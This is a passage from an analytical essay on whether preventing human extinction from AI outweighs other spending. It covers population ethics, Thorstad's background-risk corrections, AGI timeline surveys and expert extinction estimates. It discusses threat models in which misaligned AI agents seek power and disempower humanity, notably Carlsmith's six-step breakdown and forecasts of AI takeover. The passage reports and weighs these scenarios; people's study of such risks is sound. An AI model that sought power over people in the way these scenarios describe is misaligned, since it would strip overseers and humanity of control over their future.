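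Jonathan Bennett, who rejected the idea that possible people's happiness is a reason to create them, still wanted the human story to continue because it involves "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". He regarded this as a personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to show that it is a reason others should accept. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation starts from what the last one found. Stopping now would waste a chance to get much closer to that goal. Scheffler's reasons would be satisfied even if culture never changed, whereas Knutzen thinks progress itself matters. Abolishing hunger doesn't count as unfinished business in this sense, because it is a reason to improve life if humanity continues, not a reason for humanity to continue.

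More achievement may not always be better, though. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If excellence works the same way for a species, surviving longer could make its history a lesser achievement.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity itself is valuable. On his view, we should preserve what is valuable in its own right, but we need not produce as much of it as possible. This fits how many people feel, since they want humanity to last but don't want it to be as numerous as possible. Mogensen is less sure that humanity deserves to be valued this way. He cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be "a special tragedy", and he adds that anyone who wants to preserve valuable things should also mourn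 the species we are wiping out. *'Humanity'* notes that Frick leaves open what would count as humanity's survival, which matters a good deal if AIs might replace us.

None of these reasons grows in proportion to the number of people lost, so it makes no sense to multiply them by 10^14. Scheffler's depends on the projects of people now alive, and a few more generations might be enough for most of those projects. A billion people could finish a scientific project as well as a trillion, given time. Knutzen regards a longer future with fewer people as more meaningful than a shorter one with more people, even when the longer one contains less total well-being. Frick's reason might become stronger the longer humanity could last, but not the more people are alive at once.

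Reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on future people's happiness could still be weighty enough to matter in practice. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI, spending on AI risk does as much good as spending on bednets if extinction is as bad as losing 25 billion lives. The deaths of everyone alive account for 8 billion of those. Someone who thinks the end of the human story is as bad as another 17 billion deaths can therefore conclude that the two do equal good without counting future people's happiness. But nobody has a principled way to arrive at 17 billion or any other number.

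### Would the future be good?

If future lives were bad on balance, the total view would imply that extinction prevents an astronomical harm. Parfit, in the last book he published in his lifetime, leaned towards optimism but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

Pessimists about the future point to how people treat animals in their power. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many observers think those birds' lives are not worth living, though some who have studied the farms disagree. One contributor to the *Discussion Thread* warned that the expected value of the future could be very bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock. Digital minds could suffer in even greater numbers, because software is much easier to copy than chickens. Other contributors were negative utilitarians, who think only reducing suffering matters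 and so saw nothing bad in extinction itself. Few philosophers accept this view, and the usual objection is that it implies we should welcome a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. But one can reject it and still think that extreme suffering is harder to outweigh than the total view allows.

On the other side, about 84% of people in a large international survey called themselves very or quite happy, although people may overstate their happiness. Knutzen points to improving living conditions and to moral progress such as the dismantling of legal hierarchies, most of it very recent. Another contributor to the thread argued that a civilisation able to spread through space could spread happiness with little extra effort. This matters because, as *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* observes, futures in space account for most of the expected good and harm. If so, today's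 farms matter mainly as evidence of what our descendants would tolerate. Human extinction also wouldn't end animal suffering, since an engineered plague would probably spare most other species, and wild animals would go on starving and being eaten.

Doubt about whether the future will be good gradually reduces the astronomical figures, and enough doubt makes them negative. Suppose, crudely, that all future lives will be good or all will be equally bad. With a 60% chance that they are good, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the full amount, so 10^14 lives count as 2 × 10^13. At 50% the expected value is zero, and below that, extinction is the better outcome on the total view. The evidence doesn't let us estimate the probability nearly that precisely. Someone who thinks the probability is close to 50% should do more to improve the futures in which we survive, and *The Case for Strong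 Longtermism* argues that work on the goals of AI systems would be worthwhile even if humanity's continuation were bad in expectation. It doesn't follow that anyone should try to cause extinction. When a participant in the thread asked a pessimist why not, the pessimist answered that it would be hard to do without lying or killing people.

### Deciding while unsure

Few people who have looked at these objections can be certain of any one view. Greaves and Ord prefer to use expected value here too, with your confidence in each view as its probability. The simplest policy would be to act on the view you find most plausible, but if you have only 10% confidence in that view, you might choose an option that you are 90% sure is much worse.

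In their example, 7 billion people live in each century for a million years unless humanity dies out now. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being, a sacrifice equivalent to 7 million lives. On the total view, this saves 7 × 10^13 future lives × 10^-5 = 700 million lives in expectation, a net gain of 693 million. On a person-affecting view, it is close to a pure loss of 7 million lives.

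If you have 10% confidence in the total view and 90% in the person-affecting view, the total view contributes 0.1 × 693 = 69.3 million lives in favour of the sacrifice, and the person-affecting view contributes 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 million against it. The lives in favour outweigh those against by 11 to 1, even though you are 90% sure the sacrifice is a mistake. The two sides balance only when your confidence in the total view falls to about 1%.

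Critics object first to the common unit. The sum relies on the assumption that both theories put the same value on a living person's well-being and disagree only about whom to count. That assumption is natural, but neither theory requires it. Some philosophers would rescale the theories so that each has equal influence for a given level of confidence. Mogensen explains that if we rescale them over just the two options in a choice, the stakes are always equal under both theories, so the 90% view wins.

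Another complaint is that summing lets the theory with the highest stakes determine the answer. Greaves and Ord agree that nobody should act on a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire is good, however much good it would do if the theory were true. They think the total view is different, because an honest inquirer should give it a credence of at least 1% or so. That is a fair reply, and 10% is far from tiny. But they also concede that summing leads back to something very like the repugnant conclusion, even for someone who thinks the total view is almost certainly false, and they don't think it unreasonable to reject the method for that reason.

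Summing does not always favour survival either. Splitting confidence between the total view and a critical-level view is like putting all of it in a single critical-level view with a lower c. Someone with 40% in the total view and 10% in a view with c = 50 should act as if she had 50% in a view with c = 10. If future lives would fall below that level, their large number counts against survival. Negative utilitarianism, which Greaves and Ord leave out of their comparison, can also create astronomical stakes against survival. They also set aside theories that leave some outcomes unranked, such as critical-range views, because it is unclear how to assign them numbers. A 10% credence in the total view therefore dominates only if the theories share a scale and no rival theory with equally large stakes counts against survival.

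The table assumes that extinction leaves no successors and that future lives would be worth living on balance, except where it says otherwise.

| View | Size of the loss from extinction | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Astronomical | A gain if future lives would be bad on balance |
| Person-affecting view | Billions of lives | Astronomical stakes may return on a wide version if AIs succeed us |
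| Procreation asymmetry | Billions of lives | Less, or a gain, if many future lives would be miserable |
| Critical-level view | Astronomical if future lives average above c | An astronomical gain if they average below it |
| Critical-range view | Astronomical if future lives average above the band | No verdict if they average inside it |
| Average view | Astronomical if past lives are numerous enough and worse than future ones | A gain if future lives would lower the average |
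| Negative utilitarianism | None beyond the suffering of those who die | A gain if less suffering follows |
| Scheffler, Bennett and Frick's reasons | More than billions of lives, by an amount nobody can state | Less if humanity's projects or character are not worth preserving |
| 10% total view and 90% person-affecting view, summed | Astronomical | Billions of lives if each theory has an equal say |

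## Is the future worth less if other dangers follow?

The estimate of 10^14 future lives is based on the assumption that humanity survives both AI and every other danger for a million years. If a plague or a war would probably kill everyone a few centuries later, preventing extinction by AI gains only those few centuries. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad concludes that the more dangerous we think the world is, the weaker the case for making this century safer tends to become, which is the opposite of what most people on either side assume. He grants the total view and the rule of maximising expected value, so his objection applies even to readers who accept both.

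### When the danger never lets up

Thorstad starts with a model that the philosopher Toby Ord devised. Every century of human life has the same value v, humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so this century contributes v(1 − r) to the expected value of the future, the next contributes v(1 − r)², and so on:

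**Expected value of the future** = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Thorstad takes 20% as his pessimistic value for r, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe by 2100. The whole future is then worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, compared with 999v if r is 0.1%.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as they were. Our chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing all of it is worth only v. The size of the risk doesn't matter because, when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but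 the future we protect is worth proportionally less.

The pessimist's case gets weaker if we compare equal cuts in percentage points, which may seem fairer because going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.5v when the risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%.

Even with a constant risk of 20% per century, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives, assuming 10 billion lives per century. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion lowers the risk by 10^-5, the money would save 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. That is half the cost of saving a life with bednets, so AI spending would do twice as much good. On the estimate of 10^14 lives, it would do 4,000 times as much. If the constant risk were above 40% per century, bednets would do more good. The uncertainty about how much risk $1 billion removes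 is much larger than a factor of two, so we can't determine from this model which spending does more good.

### Better centuries and lasting protection

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, with more people living better lives. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one (linear growth), cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it is worth N² times as much (quadratic growth), the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². Thorstad also considers cubic growth, which might happen if humanity settled space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

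| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth in the value of future centuries makes the cut in risk worth more, especially if the risk per century is low. If that risk is 20%, the cut is worth less than five centuries even with quadratic growth.

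This part of the argument is weaker if growth is fast. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum essay, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, pointed out that a civilisation might be able to achieve more than a billion times as much per century as ours does now, judging by how little of the Sun's energy we use. Suppose humanity reached a billion v per century after ten centuries and stayed there. Even if risk stayed at 20% per century, a one-point cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 5 million v. Thorstad replies that demographers expect the population to shrink, and that expansion would have to start soon to help. So a pessimist can still find astronomical value in a short future, but only by assuming a vast population in space or on computers within about a thousand years.

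We might also do something now that lowers the risk in every later century. If each century has the same value v and the same risk r, cutting that risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At r = 20%, a cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of v, and a cut of nine-tenths, to 2%, is worth 45v. Thorstad doubts that anything we set up today could keep lowering risk for millions of years, and few institutions have lasted even a thousand.

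### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best response is the time of perils hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Under this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

If the risk is 20% this century and in every later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v. If the risk instead drops to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving this century is worth v plus another 9,999v, so the same cut is worth 0.01 × 10,000v = 100v, or 2,000 times as much. The size of the drop matters a lot, because if the later risk were 1% per century, the cut would be worth only 1v.

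The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts N centuries, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

**fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V(safe)**

where V(safe) is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The term before the plus sign is the extra life we can expect during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds v. The rest comes from a better chance of reaching safety, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. With r = 20%, a cut of a tenth in this century's risk has these values:

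| Risk per century afterwards | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(In one sentence of the paper, Thorstad gives the 160v figure for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives it for 0.01%.) He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with one who has the same daily chance for a year. The first should try hard to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she should enjoy the time she has.

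Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. If wisdom meant that all countries acted as one, the number of people that India's or China's government cares about would grow less than sevenfold, since each country has more than 15% of the world's people. For the United States, with about 4.2%, the number would grow about 24-fold. Both increases are smaller than the fall in risk the pessimist needs, which is several orders of magnitude.

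Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason to expect the risk to fall, which Thorstad considers one of the best. In his model, risk rises with what a society consumes and falls with what it spends on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety, and under some conditions the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad answers that engineered diseases and rogue AI come from new technology more than from consumption. He adds that safety research can create dangers, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. He also notes that the model describes a society that spends its resources in the best way, and pessimists generally argue that ours does not.

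Settling other planets would protect us well against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk per century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of the one in six he estimates for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Commenters on his essay reply that colonies with airlocks and early warning would still survive many plagues and wars. That seems right, but it doesn't answer his doubt about AI.

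### Could AGI end the danger?

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the idea that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is the reason that matters most here, but the paper mentions it in a footnote and says the question needs more space than a paper allows.

The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Some of his reasons have little to do with AI, such as cheap sensors and sterilisation that would stop engineered diseases, but the most far-reaching ones depend on it. An AI whose goals fit human interests could block threats from misaligned ones, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A commenter on Thorstad's essay added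 that AI may be a one-off risk, unlike nuclear war, which is a risk every year. The commenter reasoned that if the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe us out, any hostile AI that comes later will face a rival with a head start.

This argument has an advantage over the others because it relies on an assumption already behind the fear of misaligned AGI. Anyone who thinks an AGI could out-plan humanity should accept that an AGI with better goals could out-plan a terrorist with a pathogen. But people who mainly fear that someone will use a less capable model to make a plague can't use this argument, because surviving that plague would leave the next one just as likely.

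Even believers in superintelligence need the risk to fall very far and stay low for the argument to work. Thorstad points out that today's destructive technologies are unlikely to be the last ones we invent, and that risk might fall for a while and then rise again. If the risk were 0.01% in most centuries but returned to 20% in one century out of every hundred, cutting this century's risk by a point would be worth about 5v, not 100v. Shulman's AI police would keep the risk from rising again if they worked as he hopes. But a system that could enforce treaties for billions of years could also keep a tyranny in power for that long. On Bostrom's definition, a permanent tyranny may itself be an existential catastrophe, so the drop in risk has to come with a good government.

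### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Defenders of the original argument don't need to be confident in any of this. Suppose you think there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.99 × 0.05v + 0.01 × 100v, or about 1.05v. That is about 21 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

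In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that if there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it, the value of preventing extinction now falls by a factor of only 100. That hardly matters if the value started at 10^52 lives. But with 10^14 future lives, dividing by 100 leaves AI spending only 40 times better than bednets, and another hundredfold reduction would put bednets ahead.

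Bentham's Bulldog also thinks the expected value of the future is probably infinite, since there is some chance that our descendants will create infinitely many happy minds. A commenter answered that if any chance of infinite value counts, every option has infinite expected value, including doing nothing about extinction. That seems correct, so we can't use infinite expected values to decide what to fund.

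Other critics of Thorstad argue that our estimate of the risk should fall over time even if nothing in the world changes, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century. Humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries at the higher risk and a 99% chance at the lower. Anyone alive by then should therefore think the lower risk more likely, and their estimate would have fallen from 10% per century to about 2%. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar point about discount rates, showing that over long periods the lowest plausible rate dominates.

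The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that uncertainty can replace the time of perils hypothesis, for a reason raised in the same discussion of Thorstad's essay. Cutting this century's risk by a twentieth is worth 0.05v in both the dangerous world and the safe one, so it is worth 0.05v overall. Multiplying the average cut, half a percentage point, by the average value of getting through the century, about 500v, wrongly gives 2.5v. That is fifty times too much, because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. Preventing extinction becomes hugely valuable only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later, which is the time of perils hypothesis. Even a modest probability that this hypothesis is true can still add a lot to the expected value of preventing extinction.

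### Errors in the published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to longtermists' published figures. He names three errors, to do with cumulative risk, background risk and population dynamics.

Cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. Bostrom's cut of 10^-8 has to be a cut in the cumulative risk over ten million centuries, or it wouldn't save the whole billion years. That makes the cut much larger than it sounds. If every century is equally dangerous, even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long requires a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is some 100,000 times lower than 20%.

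However, this result assumes that the danger is spread evenly over time. If humanity had a 1% chance of lasting a billion years once it survived this century, lowering this century's risk by one in a million would raise the chance of lasting that long by Bostrom's 10^-8. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability to our lasting a billion years. Whether Bostrom's figure is misleading therefore depends on how likely a time of perils is.

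Background risk is the danger from everything except the threat we are working on. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They estimated that risk in three ways and assumed 10^16 years of human life were at stake. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, then also assumes the spending lowers biological risk only in this century. The table gives the most favourable cost per year of life saved.

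| Estimate of biological risk | Original | With other dangers | With other dangers, and a cut lasting one century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (2% per century) | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| Middle (0.014%) | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| Lowest (0.008%) | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. By the original figures, reducing extinction risk is much cheaper than that, but by most of the corrected ones it isn't. The corrected figures depend heavily on the 20%, though. If the total risk is 1% per century, adding the other dangers leaves the middle and lowest estimates almost unchanged, unless the cut in risk lasts only one century, in which case they rise to $1,800 and $3,000.

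Neglecting population dynamics means assuming that people will fill whatever space can hold them. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in most rich countries it has been below replacement level for decades. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world's rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, compared with the 50 million billion MacAskill had suggested. Adding the 8 billion people alive today gives 28 to 38 billion lives, not far above the 25 billion at which AI spending and bednets do equal good on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions. Lesser disasters also matter more relative to extinction if the future is smaller. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden find that wars and famines in the coming decades could prevent between a hundredth and a tenth as many future lives as extinction would.

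Nobody can forecast fertility for thousands of years. Groups with large families might come to dominate, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. He makes an exception for digital minds, which someone could program to want to multiply. As with background risk, a small chance of a much larger population would restore much of the expected total. But the case would then depend on the more speculative futures, which the estimate of 10^14 lives deliberately left out.

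### How long does our influence last?

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney supposes that we improve humanity's chance of survival, but that each year some later event, such as humanity going extinct anyway, may wipe out the difference we made. He assumes that the probability of such an event, r, is the same every year.

He then compares two ways of spending $1 million. One funds health programmes that are certain to produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one). The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that people then spread out from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each star they settle adds a twentieth of what Earth produces. The result depends heavily on how long our influence lasts, because the number of stars within reach grows with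 the cube of time. Preventing extinction does more good if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. If humanity never left Earth, r would have to be below roughly one in a hundred million a year.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. His threshold implies that $1 million raises the chance of survival by about 2 in 10^14, while Greaves and MacAskill's guess works out at 1 in 10^8, about 500,000 times as much. His r also applies only after the first thousand years, so it can be low even if this century is very dangerous. Thorstad, however, reruns the model with settlers who spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on to the next star, five light years away. This change in the speed of settlement alone lowers the threshold to 0.145% a century, making it nearly ten times stricter.

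Tarsney concludes that people who simply maximise expected value have a fairly robust reason to favour the far future, but that on some plausible views of the world, this reason depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Many people would refuse to act on a reason like that.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Tarsney allows for our influence on the future to fade, but he assumes that it starts out in the right direction. Philosophers call doubt about that assumption "cluelessness." Thorstad gives the example of driving down a street and running over someone who would have founded a world government. But the victim might instead have been its chief opponent, or the government might have been a bad one.

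Accidents like that seem to cancel out, since we have no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one. Work on AI is harder to judge, because there are specific reasons to expect both. Research that makes AI systems easier to control might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also speed up development by making the systems more useful to companies. We can't assume that these effects are equal just because we don't know which is larger.

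Longtermists often reply that preventing extinction largely avoids the problem, because it doesn't require us to predict what our descendants will do in a million years. In their view, we only need to identify a danger today, reduce it, and be reasonably confident that the future will be worth having. This is a good answer for asteroids, which we can see and whose paths we can calculate, but it is less convincing for AI, where experts disagree about which measures reduce the danger.

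Not knowing the long-run effects of our actions is no reason to prefer work on present harms either, at least for someone who counts all consequences. Saving a child from malaria changes who is born for the rest of history, and so does stopping a biased algorithm from denying someone a job. This uncertainty favors work on present harms only if we give more weight to effects we can foresee and check.

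Thorstad adds that anyone who accepts his three corrections should expect to need more. If careful authors missed background risk and falling fertility, their estimates probably missed other things too. Omissions can bias an estimate in either direction, but the undiscovered ones are more likely to have inflated the value of preventing extinction, because people who already thought it was overwhelmingly important produced most of these estimates.

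## How likely is AGI within a given horizon, and extinction if it comes?

In their comparison with bednets, Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century. Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) was 10%, a hundred times as high. He thought there was about a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would arrive by 2120, and a 20% chance that we would then lose control of our future. His figure for extinction alone would be lower, because existential catastrophe includes other outcomes. But McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that Ord had already assumed humanity would work hard to prevent the catastrophe when he arrived at 10%.

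Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* lists them, and the probabilities are the ones Carlsmith gave in 2021, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
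3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This grows until all of humanity is disempowered (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Steps 1 and 2 come to 52% and the other four to about 10%, so Carlsmith gave the technology roughly the same chance as Ord, with a deadline fifty years earlier, but thought disaster half as likely to follow. He later raised his total to more than 10%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

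Since then, AI researchers' estimates of when AGI will arrive have changed more than their estimates of how dangerous it will be. Between 2022 and 2023, their median date for machines that can do every task better than people moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both in a 2016 survey that McAleese cites and in 2023, when the question was about extinction or something similarly permanent.

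### When might AGI arrive?

The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The 2047 date is for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their median date was more than 69 years later, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier date has received far more publicity.

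The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer source, regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's results for April and May. AGI here means a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals on nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters expected it slightly sooner, with a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

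People who work on AI risk expect AGI much sooner. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a conference on existential risk in 2026. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than people. These answers may skew early, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 is less likely to make a career of preparing for it. One commenter also complained that the organisers had invited people from a single circle of like-minded groups.

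Measurements of current AI abilities offer a check on these opinions. The non-profit METR tests AI models on tasks that people have also attempted. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time in November at about 3.6 months. The horizon of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

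If that rate continued, models would handle tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, by the autumn of 2028. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that errors in timing the human testers could make the measured time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would barely change the doubling time. An error that large would shift the 2028 date by only about four months.

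It matters much more whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. The 27-hour horizon is for tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too fast. He is right that a 27-hour horizon on test problems doesn't mean a 27-hour horizon in an office, but the success rate on OpenAI's research tasks had doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

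AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed some 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether AI that improves AI would produce a runaway increase in ability.

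### How likely is extinction if AGI arrives?

Hardly any survey asks for the chance of extinction given AGI. Most ask for the chance of a disaster by some date, and the type of disaster varies between surveys. The table draws on AI Impacts' survey, the survey of safety leaders, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, and the expert panel's survey of May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

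| Who answered | What AI would cause | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Death of at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Death of at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
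| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

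The panel's last figure comes closest to the second factor, because "rapid" progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. But that figure is for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which would leave more than 7 billion people alive. Experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a disaster of that size. Applying the same ratio to the panel's 10% would give about a 2.5% chance of extinction.

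Answers varied widely around the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the researchers, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high answers. The share who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). One version of the question counted only catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI. Its median was 10%, twice that of the version covering every way AI might cause the same outcome, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One put extinction itself below 10% and was mainly worried about permanent disempowerment.

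The same distinction matters for the high estimates that individuals gave in 2026. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to the death of every human within the next 300 years. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that eventually leads to extinction.

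Evan Hubinger's personal estimate is a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, talks about AI takeover instead. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a "high risk" of a takeover within three years. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano said in an interview that he thought a takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that the forecaster Eli Lifland was "very worried" that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

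Other researchers have given higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, and OpenAI's Marcus Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Three years earlier, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had drawn attention by giving a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes. These estimates are a poor guide to what the typical researcher thinks, because the public hears mostly from the people with the most frightening numbers.

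### How the horizon changes the answer

A probability of AGI needs a stated horizon. In the illustrative table below, the slower forecast roughly follows the expert panel and the faster one follows the safety leaders, with guesses for the years they didn't cover. The table multiplies each chance of AGI by a low and a high estimate of the chance of extinction given AGI.

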